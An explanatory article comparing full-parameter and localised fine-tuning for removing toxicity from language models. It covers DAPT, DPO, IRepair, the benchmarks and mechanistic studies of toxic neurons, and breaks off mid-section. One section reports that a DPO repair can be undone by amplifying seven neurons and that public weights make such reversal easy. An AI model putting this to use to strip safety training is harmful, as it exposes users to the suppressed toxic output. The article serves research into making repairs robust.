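# Full-parameter versus localised fine-tuning for repairing unwanted behaviour in language models

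## What model repair is and the choices a repair method makes

Model repair means further training or editing a finished language model to remove one specific unwanted behaviour while preserving its other behaviour. Most direct comparisons of repair methods deal with toxicity. A model trained on web pages learns insults and slurs from them, and it will sometimes finish a harmless sentence with one. Training a new model on cleaner text is expensive, so developers look for ways to change the model they already have.

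Full-parameter fine-tuning is further training that can change every number in the model. Localised fine-tuning changes only a selected part of the model, in the hope that this part causes the unwanted behaviour and that the model's other behaviour will stay the same. A method may also add a penalty to keep that other behaviour close to what it was, and its training may target whole responses or something narrower. Comparing these choices requires some understanding of what the numbers in a model do and how training changes them.

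### Parameters, blocks and a training step

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "So I'm starting to think she's full of". GPT-2 medium, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, ranks a swear word as the most likely next token and "it" as the second. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

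The parameters are the numbers in the model that determine these probabilities. The models in the main toxicity comparisons have between 0.8 and 2.8 billion parameters, which is small even compared with GPT-3 from 2020, which has 175 billion. Most parameters are in weight matrices. All these models are transformers, which arrange the matrices in a stack of blocks. Each token enters the stack as a vector (1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium), and each block adds another vector to it.

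A block has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes it, reads from the current and earlier positions in the text, weights them, and writes what it gathers into the current position. The feed-forward part then processes each position by itself. Lee and colleagues write it as a sum over neurons:

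$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the current position and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly neuron $i$ responds to $x$. The neuron then adds the value vector $v_i$, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. GPT-2 medium has 24 blocks with 4,096 of these neurons in each. Lee and colleagues found that some have value vectors whose most favoured tokens are nearly all swear words or insults. Findings like this are a large part of why localised repair looks plausible.

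Training works through a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. The usual loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a training text:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step:

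$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Suppose the training text continues politely at a place where the model had given an insult a probability of 0.3. At the output, the gradient pushes the polite token's score up in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's own probability. Polite text therefore trains a model away from insults, but mostly in places where the model had considered them fairly likely. Backpropagation then carries the gradient through the blocks to nearly every parameter, including those with no special connection to insults. The NLL doesn't identify which part of the model is at fault, so a localised method needs some other way to choose which part to update.

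### Between filtering the data and filtering the output

Developers can intervene earlier or later than this. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (Li and Wang, 2025) and *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) both sort the options into three stages. The first is pre-training, where developers can remove toxic documents from the data or alter the training objective. This addresses the source of the problem, but it requires training from scratch and does not help with a model already in use.

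Run-time methods, at the other end, leave the parameters unchanged and control the output. The simplest is a list of banned words. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tried one on GPT-2 in *RealToxicityPrompts*, and the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 88 to 81 percent when the prompts were toxic. They had much more success with PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to shift the model's internal activations as it generates text. But PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

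Repair sits between the two. It requires extra computation once, during training, and the repaired model then runs at its old speed. But changing parameters risks affecting everything that depends on them, so there is a dispute over how much of the model to change. The meaning of "model repair" is also somewhat unsettled. Li and Wang at first reserve the term for methods that change selected components, then use it for full-parameter methods too. The wider sense is more useful here because the question is which of these two kinds of method repairs better.

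### Every parameter, one block, or a low-rank correction

GPT-2 medium, for example, has about 355 million parameters. One block contains four 1,024 by 1,024 attention matrices and two 1,024 by 4,096 feed-forward matrices, which together have about 12.6 million weights, or 3.5 percent of the model.

A full-parameter update applies the gradient step to all 355 million parameters, while a single-block update applies it only to the 12.6 million in one block and leaves the rest unchanged. IRepair, the method of Imtiaz and colleagues, updates only the block most sensitive to a batch of bad examples at each step. Because it chooses the block again each time, it may change many blocks over a whole run.

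LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is easy to mistake for a localised method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it to make fine-tuning cheaper. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ of $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is small, sometimes as small as 1. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the model is initially identical to the original. After training, a developer can add $BA$ to $W_0$ and discard the two factors. On GPT-3, training only these factors reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

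The product $BA$, however, has as many entries as $W_0$, and in general none of them is zero. With rank 8 on all six matrices of every block in GPT-2 medium, LoRA trains about 3.5 million numbers, less than a third of what a single-block update trains, but it can change all 302 million weights in the stack. The low rank restricts the form of the change within each matrix but not where in the model the change happens.

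LoRA can also be localised by attaching it to a single block, but common practice has been moving towards applying it more widely. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices in their experiments, whereas *LoRA Without Regret*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports better results with LoRA on every weight matrix. In its experiments, attention-only LoRA did worse than feed-forward-only LoRA even with about the same number of trained parameters (0.25 against 0.24 billion). *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. A result about LoRA is therefore weak evidence about either full-parameter or localised fine-tuning.

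### How researchers measure a repair

Most direct comparisons of repair methods use the same test, with training data from Lee and colleagues. They used sentences from WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, as prompts and generated two continuations for each, giving 24,576 pairs. They generated the non-toxic continuation by taking GPT-2's most probable token at each step. For the toxic one, they steered GPT-2 with PPLM, using a classifier they had trained on 561,808 online comments labelled for toxicity. Some repair methods train only on the non-toxic continuations, while others also use the toxic ones, either as examples to avoid or to identify which part of the model to change. The toxic continuations are synthetic and come from one small model steered by one classifier.

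The test prompts come from Gehman and colleagues, who drew 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each in half. The first half is the prompt, and the model writes its own second half. Repair studies mostly use a small "challenge" subset of prompts that led every unmodified model in the original experiments to produce highly toxic text. Gehman and colleagues count 1,225 such prompts, while Lee and colleagues and Imtiaz and colleagues both use 1,199. Li and Wang describe the subset as 50 prompts, the number that Imtiaz and colleagues set aside for tuning. This may be a mistake, but if Li and Wang did test on only 50 prompts, their scores are much noisier than the others.

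In either case, these are worst-case prompts. Many are toxic themselves, and many of the innocuous ones break off after words like "full of". A lower score on them suggests that the model's worst-case behaviour has improved, but it does not measure how often the model produces toxic text in ordinary use.

Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" in a way that drives people out of a discussion. A model's toxicity score is the average over its continuations, which repair papers often rescale to 0–100. An average of 20 on that scale can come from continuations that all score about 20, or from one in five scoring near 100 while the rest score near 0.

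Gehman and colleagues compared the classifier's scores with their own judgments and found a correlation of 0.83 on 100 human-written documents but only 0.65 on 100 GPT-2 outputs. Repair tests grade machine text, so the lower figure is the relevant one. They also noted that such classifiers overrate toxicity in African American English and in harmless sentences that name a minority identity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects errors in the other direction, chiefly hateful statements that contain no hateful words. Because of these errors, a model that stops swearing but still insults people by implication will look repaired, and a model may also score better simply because it stops mentioning gay people.

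The classifier has also changed over the years without version numbers. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts data with a newer version. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, a net drop of 49 percent in the number of toxic prompts. Researchers were still using the same prompts and classifier in May 2026, for instance in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026). Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the classifier's last day of service, after which nobody will be able to use it to rescore an old model's output.

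Studies use perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token on a fixed text, to measure how much a repair harms a model's general language modelling. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Studies report perplexity on the test portion of WikiText-2 and on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. Imtiaz and colleagues cut both corpora into segments of 1,024 tokens and average over the tokens, so their LAMBADA figure seems closer to a second measure of fluency than to the last-word test the benchmark was designed for.

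Perplexity is an average, so it could barely change even if a repair ruined a rare skill. It also does not test whether a model still follows instructions or gets its facts right. The prompts in the repair pairs come from the training portion of WikiText-2, so damage may well look smaller on this kind of text than on text such as dialogue or code.

The two measures also don't test whether the model's own text makes sense. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text that people wrote, and the toxicity score measures only how toxic the model's own text is. A repaired model that answered every challenge prompt with polite nonsense could do well on both. Lee and colleagues partly guarded against this by measuring the overlap between the model's continuations and the real continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences. Imtiaz and colleagues and Li and Wang left this measure out.

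The set-up affects scores even before any repair. Unrepaired GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters, has a toxicity score of 48.22 in Imtiaz and colleagues and 44.78 in Li and Wang. Retraining the classifier might explain that difference, but it cannot explain why the same model's perplexity on WikiText-2 is 17.40 in the first study and 18.53 in the second. It is therefore much safer to compare methods within one study than to compare scores across studies.

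### Five methods side by side

Li and Wang compared five repair methods. Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) continues next-token training on desirable text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour the better of two responses. IRepair also trains on the desirable text but updates only the block it has selected. The other two methods are versions of DAPT and IRepair with a KL penalty. This loss term grows as the repaired model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before the repair. Li and Wang classify the five as follows.

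| Method | Updates all parameters | KL penalty | Selects parameters by their link to the fault | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPT | yes | no | no | NLL |
| DAPT + KL | yes | yes | no | NLL + KL |
| DPO | yes | no | no | pairwise preference |
| IRepair | no | no | yes | NLL |
| IRepair + KL | no | yes | yes | NLL + KL |

The KL column says "no" for DPO because DPO has no separate penalty term. Its loss still compares the model with a frozen reference copy throughout training, so the model is less free to drift than under plain DAPT.

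These methods can be compared to see what the penalty adds at either scope, because DAPT and IRepair each appear with and without it. They are less useful for deciding which parameters to update, because the first and third columns are exact opposites. Every method that updates all the parameters leaves out localisation, and every other method updates a part selected for its link to the fault. If IRepair beats DAPT, the reason may be that it found the right block, or that updating only a few percent of the weights, wherever they are, disturbs the rest of the model less.

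A localised repair may work because it updates the right parameters or just because it updates fewer of them. Separating these explanations requires a comparison method that updates part of the model, chosen without assuming the fault is there. Hu and colleagues list an example from earlier work on other tasks, which trains only the last two layers of GPT-2. A random-location control is cleaner because it updates the same number of parameters as the localised method but picks them at random. LoRA cannot replace this control because its correction can reach every block.

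The methods also differ in step size. Imtiaz and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the rate for IRepair was 20 times that for DAPT. When both methods used the KL penalty, the ratio was still 10. They argue that a localised method can take larger steps because it changes so little of the model. They may be right, but any advantage of IRepair over DAPT in their experiments reflects the combined effect of using a small region, choosing that region and taking much larger steps.

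## The case for updating every parameter

Localised fine-tuning requires choosing which part of the model to update, and the choice may be wrong. Full-parameter fine-tuning avoids this choice. Nobody fully understands how a language model produces an insult, for example. Several blocks may contribute, and which ones matter may depend on the prompt. When every parameter can change, gradient descent can use any change that lowers the loss, including changes in parts of the model that researchers would not have thought to update.

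Updating every parameter can lower the loss by a given amount with a smaller total change to the weights. A small step against the gradient lowers the loss by roughly the length of the step times the length of the gradient, and the squared length of the full gradient is the sum of the squared lengths for the separate blocks. If all 24 blocks of GPT-2 medium have gradients of equal length, and we ignore the parameters outside the blocks, each block's gradient is $1/\sqrt{24}$ as long as the full gradient. A single-block update then has to move about 4.9 times as far to lower the loss by the same amount. This advantage disappears if one block has nearly all of the gradient. The calculation also ignores side effects, and a short move through 24 blocks could well disturb more unrelated behaviour than a longer move in one.

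### DAPT: training on desirable text

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) introduced domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They continued pretraining a model on text from one field, such as biomedical papers or news, and it then did better on classification tasks from that field. Gehman and colleagues later applied the method to non-toxic text to make GPT-2 less toxic.

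For a prompt $x$ and a desirable continuation $y^+$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{DAPT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_1, \dots, y^+_{t-1})$$

Full-parameter fine-tuning minimises the ordinary negative log-likelihood of text that the developers have chosen, and each gradient step updates every parameter. Training stops when the loss on held-out examples no longer falls.

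DAPT needs no toxic examples and no second copy of the model. But its loss reduces the probability of toxic continuations only indirectly, by raising the probability of desirable tokens, and it has no term to preserve the model's behaviour on other kinds of text.

### DPO: training on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older procedure, developers train a reward model on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to get high rewards. DPO trains the language model on the choices directly, with a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from an objective with a KL constraint. For a single pair, which *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also writes out separately, the loss is

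$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(z), \qquad z = \beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the preferred continuation and $y^-$ the rejected one. The first logarithm is positive if the preferred continuation has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and the second is positive if the rejected one has. Their difference measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred continuation, and the constant $\beta$ scales that difference. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that a person would prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$. The loss is small when that number is close to 1.

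In an invented pair of one-token continuations, the reference model gives the polite token a probability of 0.20 and the swear word 0.30. The table uses $\beta = 0.1$, as in Lee and colleagues' toxicity experiments.

| State of the model | Polite token | Swear word | Difference of logarithms | $z$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After training, outcome A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.150 | 0.621 |
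| After training, outcome B | 0.10 | 0.033 | 1.50 | 0.150 | 0.621 |

In outcome A, the polite token has gained probability and the swear word's probability has fallen by two thirds. Outcome B has the same loss, even though the polite token is half as likely as before, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Most of the probability in outcome B has gone to tokens in neither continuation, and the loss for this pair doesn't depend on whether those tokens are any good.

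The loss also falls slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference has to reach about 22 before $\sigma(z)$ is 0.9. That would be an enormous change for one token, but the log-probability of a longer continuation is a sum over its tokens. Two continuations of 20 tokens each reach 22 with an average difference of 1.1 per position.

The gradient makes the comparison with DAPT easier:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-z)\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right]$$

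The first term in the brackets gives the same direction as a DAPT step on the preferred continuation. The second term, which DPO adds, pushes the model away from the rejected continuation. The factor in front weights each pair. It starts at 0.05 in the example and has fallen only to 0.046 by either outcome, but it approaches zero once the model strongly favours the preferred continuation. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. The formula doesn't refer to any block or neuron, so the gradient alone determines where the changes are made.

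### What DPO changed in GPT-2

In 2024, Lee and colleagues studied where DPO had changed GPT-2 medium. They first trained a linear probe, a direction in the model's 1,024-dimensional vector space that separates toxic from non-toxic comments. It classified 94 percent of held-out comments correctly. They then compared this direction with the value vectors of the model's 98,304 feed-forward neurons and kept the 128 whose vectors were closest to it in direction. Some of these neurons, such as neuron 770 in layer 19, make swear words more likely. Another does the same for "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

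These directions affect the output. When Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe direction from the model's last-layer vector during generation, the toxicity score fell from 45.3 to 24.5. Subtracting the value vector of neuron 770 instead reduced it to 30.5. They chose the size of the subtraction so that perplexity would be about the same as after DPO.

DPO itself reduced the score to 20.8, after training on roughly a quarter of the 24,576 pairs. The weights barely changed: every set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version, and the toxic value vectors were still there. But the toxic neurons responded less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier blocks added up to a consistent shift that moved the neurons' input vector away from their key vectors.

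Much of this shift came from inactive neurons. GPT-2's non-linear function gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output instead of zero, so each one adds a small negative multiple of its value vector. DPO had moved most of the value vectors in the opposite direction to the overall shift, so multiplying them by a negative number made these changes add to the shift. A researcher looking for strongly active toxic neurons would have missed these inactive ones.

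Lee and colleagues then reversed the repair by taking the seven neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe direction and multiplying their key vectors by ten. This made the neurons respond to a much wider range of inputs. Toxicity rose from 20.8 to 45.8, slightly above the original 45.3, while perplexity barely changed. They concluded that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons without removing the model's ability to produce toxic text.

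Multiplying key vectors by ten is a drastic change, though. Lee and colleagues' results table compares the altered model with ordinary GPT-2, not with an unrepaired GPT-2 whose same seven key vectors have been multiplied. If the multiplication alone made GPT-2 far more toxic, some of the returning toxicity would come from amplification rather than from losing DPO's effect.

The published version of the study adds Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, in which Lee and colleagues only partly reversed DPO's effect. DPO had reduced the toxicity score from 35.9 to 13.8. Llama 2 scales each value vector by the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. Forcing as few as eight gates open raised the score to 21.7, undoing 36 percent of DPO's reduction. Tripling the other number raised it to 24.4, undoing 48 percent.

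### How much the toxic neurons explain

In GPT-2, then, toxicity seemed to depend on a small number of neurons, and DPO seemed to work by making them less active. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO works this way. The team included Andrew Lee, the earlier study's first author. They used the same training pairs and 1,199 challenge prompts on four models: GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured toxicity with a different classifier, Detoxify, so their scores aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues'.

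Their main tool was activation patching, which copies part of one model's internal behaviour into another. They ran the repaired model on the challenge prompts, generated 20 tokens for each, and recorded every feed-forward neuron's average activation (the number by which the neuron multiplies its value vector). Then they set a chosen group of neurons in the unrepaired model to those averages, without changing its weights. If DPO works by reducing this group's activations, the patched model should produce about as little unwanted output as the repaired one.

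In GPT-2 medium, DPO reduced toxicity from 54.5 to 21.0, a fall of 33.5 points. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe reduced it only to 46.5, a fall of 8.0 points, or 24 percent of DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues also tried a smaller group, the neurons with at least one toxic word among the ten tokens they promote most.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Neurons favouring toxic words | Share of DPO's effect | 256 most toxic-aligned neurons, as share of all | Share of DPO's effect |
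|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 98,304 | 59 | 19.7% | 0.26% | 23.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 239,616 | 3 | 0.4% | 0.11% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 458,752 | 14 | 0.6% | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 7 | 2.0% | 0.06% | 3.1% |

In their summary, Yang and colleagues write that toxic neurons make up less than 0.05 percent of feed-forward neurons and account for 2.5 to 24 percent of the fall in toxicity. These two figures seem to describe different groups of neurons. The range of 2.5 to 24 percent is for the groups of 256, which are 0.06 to 0.26 percent of the neurons, based on the models' layer sizes. The figure of 0.05 percent fits the smaller groups, except in GPT-2, where 59 neurons are 0.06 percent. The smaller groups account for 0.4 to 19.7 percent of the fall.

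The share also depends on the measurement method. Two early versions of the analysis, *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* and *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO*, used projections onto a probe and gave 31.8 and 4.9 percent. Patching may slightly overstate the toxic neurons' share, because holding a neuron at a constant low average also stops it from firing strongly on particular prompts, which DPO may not prevent. Even so, every estimate leaves at least two thirds of the effect unexplained.

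To find the rest, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's contribution along the toxicity direction $W$ had fallen:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\mathrm{pre}} v_i^{\mathrm{pre}} - m_i^{\mathrm{dpo}} v_i^{\mathrm{dpo}}\right)\cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $m_i$ is the neuron's average activation and $v_i$ its value vector, before and after DPO. The contribution fell in 52 to 58 percent of neurons and rose in the others. The overall reduction is therefore the balance of a very large number of small effects in both directions.

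They divided the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the value vector points with or against the toxicity direction and whether the original activation was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the group with vectors that point with the toxicity direction and positive activations. Patching this group in GPT-2 medium reduced toxicity to 40.7. Adding the group with vectors that point against it and negative activations brought the score down to 21.6, almost the same as DPO, and adding the other two brought it to 13.9. With all four groups patched, Mistral also ended up less toxic than after DPO, while Gemma and Llama ended up slightly more toxic. The patched models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text.

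This is good evidence that DPO's effect is a sum over many neurons, but weaker evidence for four distinct mechanisms. Yang and colleagues report that activations fall in neurons aligned with toxicity and rise in those pointing the other way, but this is nearly true by definition. They selected neurons whose toxic contributions fell, and because DPO barely changes the value vectors, those contributions could hardly fall except through these changes in activation. Across all neurons, the correlation between alignment with the probe and change in activation was at most 0.004, and they describe the changes as "largely random". The four groups also contain more than half of all feed-forward neurons, so it is not very surprising that copying the helpful half of DPO's changes works about as well as copying all of them.

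### Spread-out changes do not prove a spread-out fault

The reanalysis helps the case for full-parameter repair by showing that DPO halved Gemma's toxicity without anyone having to find the neurons that promoted toxic words. Before repair, Gemma had a toxicity score of 48.8, not far below GPT-2's 54.5, yet only three of its 239,616 feed-forward neurons recognisably promoted such words. A developer who planned to repair Gemma by finding and correcting these neurons would have found very few.

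DPO would probably spread its changes across the network whether or not the repair required it, so the spread doesn't show that a repair has to change the whole network. DPO's gradient reaches every parameter, and small changes in many places are the shortest way to lower the loss unless one place dominates the gradient. Regularisation towards the reference model also discourages large changes. Both Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues suspect that this regularisation causes the spread, and Yang and colleagues had added an extra KL penalty to their DPO training. In earlier fine-tuning experiments on synthetic tasks, the model learned small "wrappers" in its late layers, and Lee and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because those experiments had no KL term. If they are right, the spread comes from the training method rather than from toxicity.

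As a baseline, Yang and colleagues also tested a much more concentrated intervention, subtracting a multiple of the probe direction from the last-layer vector at every position. This achieved 50 percent of DPO's toxicity reduction in Mistral, 63 percent in Llama, 70 percent in GPT-2 and 94 percent in Gemma. Perplexity was slightly worse than after DPO in all four models, and Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences got noticeably worse. In GPT-2, subtracting a fixed vector at every position has the same effect as changing the 1,024 output bias terms of one feed-forward part. So changing 1,024 of the model's 355 million parameters can apparently achieve most of the toxicity reduction that DPO achieved by changing all of them.

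The effect of DPO on the model's internal vectors may be simple too. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, summarise earlier work that approximates it as a shift along one direction, roughly the same for every prompt:

$$h_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha\, d^\star$$

where $h_0(x)$ is the original vector, $d^\star$ the direction and $\alpha$ the size of the shift. They note that this relies on a local approximation and that a fixed direction can't represent every behaviour that depends on context. For toxicity, it agrees with the consistent shift that Lee and colleagues saw in GPT-2. If the approximation is good, DPO uses millions of small weight changes to produce something that a far smaller change could also produce.

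None of this shows that localised fine-tuning works better. The patching experiments traced how DPO reduces toxicity, but the parts of the model involved may not be where the toxicity came from or the best place to correct it. IRepair, which updates one block at a time, tests that more directly. The remaining argument for updating every parameter is the more modest one that the developer doesn't need to know where the fault is. That is still a considerable practical advantage when the methods for finding faults are as unreliable as they appear to be in Gemma.

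### Suppressing a behaviour without removing it

Lee and colleagues' reversal raises a more serious problem, because if the toxic value vectors survive and a change to seven neurons can bring the behaviour back, DPO has hidden the fault instead of correcting it. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked" and suggest that small disruptions anywhere in the model might expose them. Their evidence is indirect, since they measured how widely the repair is spread, not how easily a random disruption breaks it. But a repair made of many tiny adjustments looks fragile if anyone trains the model further.

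Defenders of full-parameter repair can reasonably reply that removing the capability may be the wrong goal. Before this objection arose, Rafailov and colleagues wanted a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it could correct them, while still writing good code itself. They also wanted a model to know about a misconception that half of all people believe without repeating it half the time. A model that moderates comments likewise has to recognise insults. On this view, the surviving toxic neurons may hold useful knowledge, and the repair has succeeded if the model stops using them to generate text.

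The reply is strongest when the developer keeps control of the weights. A person who can only send prompts cannot multiply key vectors by ten, though they may find prompts that produce the same effect. The reply is much weaker if the weights are public, because anyone can then edit or retrain the model.

The objection may also not count against updating every parameter. Lee and colleagues' conjecture about the KL term implies that the ties to the reference model, more than the number of parameters updated, left the toxic neurons intact. DAPT also updates every parameter but has no such ties. A localised method could just as well suppress a behaviour by making one block cancel the output of another. To show that localised repair is harder to undo, researchers would have to try to restore the behaviour in both kinds of repaired model, using the same methods.

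## The case for updating only the parameters most tied to the fault

The argument for localised repair comes largely from software engineering. When a program gives a wrong result, a developer usually patches the lines that cause the error and leaves the rest alone, because the rest presumably works and every extra change could introduce a new bug. Automated repair tools often follow the same rule. DirectFix, a 2015 tool that Imtiaz and colleagues cite as an inspiration, looks for the repair that changes a program's structure least.

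In 1984 Mark Weiser described program slicing, which helps find the code behind a bug. It starts from a result, such as a variable with a wrong value, and keeps only the statements that could have affected it. Imtiaz and colleagues apply this idea to language models, with a batch of toxic continuations in place of the wrong value. The "slice" is the block most sensitive to that batch. They expect training that concentrates on this block to be more effective, and to do less damage because unrelated parameters keep their values. In their own toxicity tests, their method, IRepair, removed more toxicity on average than the methods that update every parameter.

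A statement in a program has a definite job, and a developer can read it, change it and rerun the tests, but a block in a language model contributes to nearly every token the model writes, including both insults and harmless text. Toxicity is also not a bug in the usual sense, because a model that picks up insults from web pages has learned its training data correctly. The argument for localised repair therefore holds only if toxicity depends on some blocks much more than on others and there is a reliable way to find those blocks.

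### How IRepair chooses a block and updates it

One training step of IRepair goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of four non-toxic examples and the four toxic examples that share their prompts.
2. Run the model on the toxic examples, calculate their average NLL and backpropagate to get a gradient for every block. Don't update anything yet.
3. Calculate the length, or norm, of each block's gradient.
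4. Choose the block with the largest norm, clear the gradients and freeze all the other parameters.
5. Calculate the NLL of the non-toxic examples and make one gradient step on the chosen block.

The next step uses a new batch and a new choice of parameters to update. Training stops when the loss on held-out examples has not improved for 30 iterations. IRepair + KL adds its penalty to the loss in the last step.

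For a block $b$ with parameters $\theta_b$, the norm in step 3 is

$$S_b = \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_b} L_{\mathrm{bad}} \right\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in b} \left(\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{bad}}}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is the average NLL of the toxic examples. Imtiaz and colleagues call $S_b$ the block's sensitivity.

IRepair uses the toxic examples only to choose where to update the model. It then trains with the same loss as DAPT, which, unlike DPO's loss, has no term that makes toxic continuations less likely. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the block with the most influence on toxic text is also a good one to train on polite text.

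Earlier slicing methods for neural networks used activations instead of gradients. Many of those networks have neurons that output zero when inactive, so a researcher can treat such a neuron as irrelevant to the current input. This does not work for attention, where a negative number can matter as much as a positive one. Attention multiplies a query number by a key number to determine how much weight an earlier token gets, and in Imtiaz and colleagues' example the highest score, 15, comes from multiplying −3 by −5. The earlier methods also needed a threshold for how much of the network to select, and tuning it takes a lot of computation in a large model. IRepair avoids the threshold by always selecting exactly one block.

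### Two steps of IRepair on a small example

This example uses an invented model with three blocks of two parameters each. The table gives each block's gradient on the toxic batch, with the gradient's norm after the colon.

| Step | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Chosen block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4): 0.5 | (1.2, −0.5): 1.3 | (0.6, 0.8): 1.0 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.3): 0.5 | (0.6, −0.8): 1.0 | (0.72, 0.96): 1.2 | 3 |

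At step 1, block 2 has the largest norm. Suppose its parameters are (2.00, 1.00), its gradient on the non-toxic batch is (0.5, −1.0) and the learning rate is 0.1. The update moves the parameters to (1.95, 1.10). The toxic gradient of (1.2, −0.5) has no further role.

At step 2, block 3 has the largest norm. If its parameters are (0.50, −1.00) and its non-toxic gradient is (−0.4, 0.2), they move to (0.54, −1.02). Block 2 keeps its values from step 1, and block 1 keeps its original ones. A method that chose its block only once, at the start, would have updated block 2 again.

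The choice of block may have changed because the first update altered the model, or because the second batch contained different toxic text. Imtiaz and colleagues see both as reasons to choose again each time, since updates can shift to another block once one is repaired, and different toxic examples may depend on different blocks. But a batch of four examples is small, so some of the switching in a real run is probably noise.

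The example also shows how a method that updates one block per step can change most of a model. GPT-2 XL has 48 blocks, and the version of IRepair without a KL penalty ran for 4,700 steps on it, enough to update every block almost 100 times. Imtiaz and colleagues do not report how many different blocks IRepair changed over a run, or how often it chose each one. They explain the method's limited side effects partly by saying that most parameters keep their original values. That is true of any single step, but their results don't establish it for a whole run. A log of the chosen blocks would show whether it holds.

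### What a large gradient norm does and does not show

The norm $S_b$ is the most that the loss on the toxic batch can change, per unit of distance, when a small step moves only block $b$. A small change to a block with a large norm can therefore have a large effect on the probability the model assigns to the toxic text. At step 1 of the example, moving block 2 by 0.01 can raise the loss on the toxic text by up to about 0.013, compared with 0.005 for block 1.

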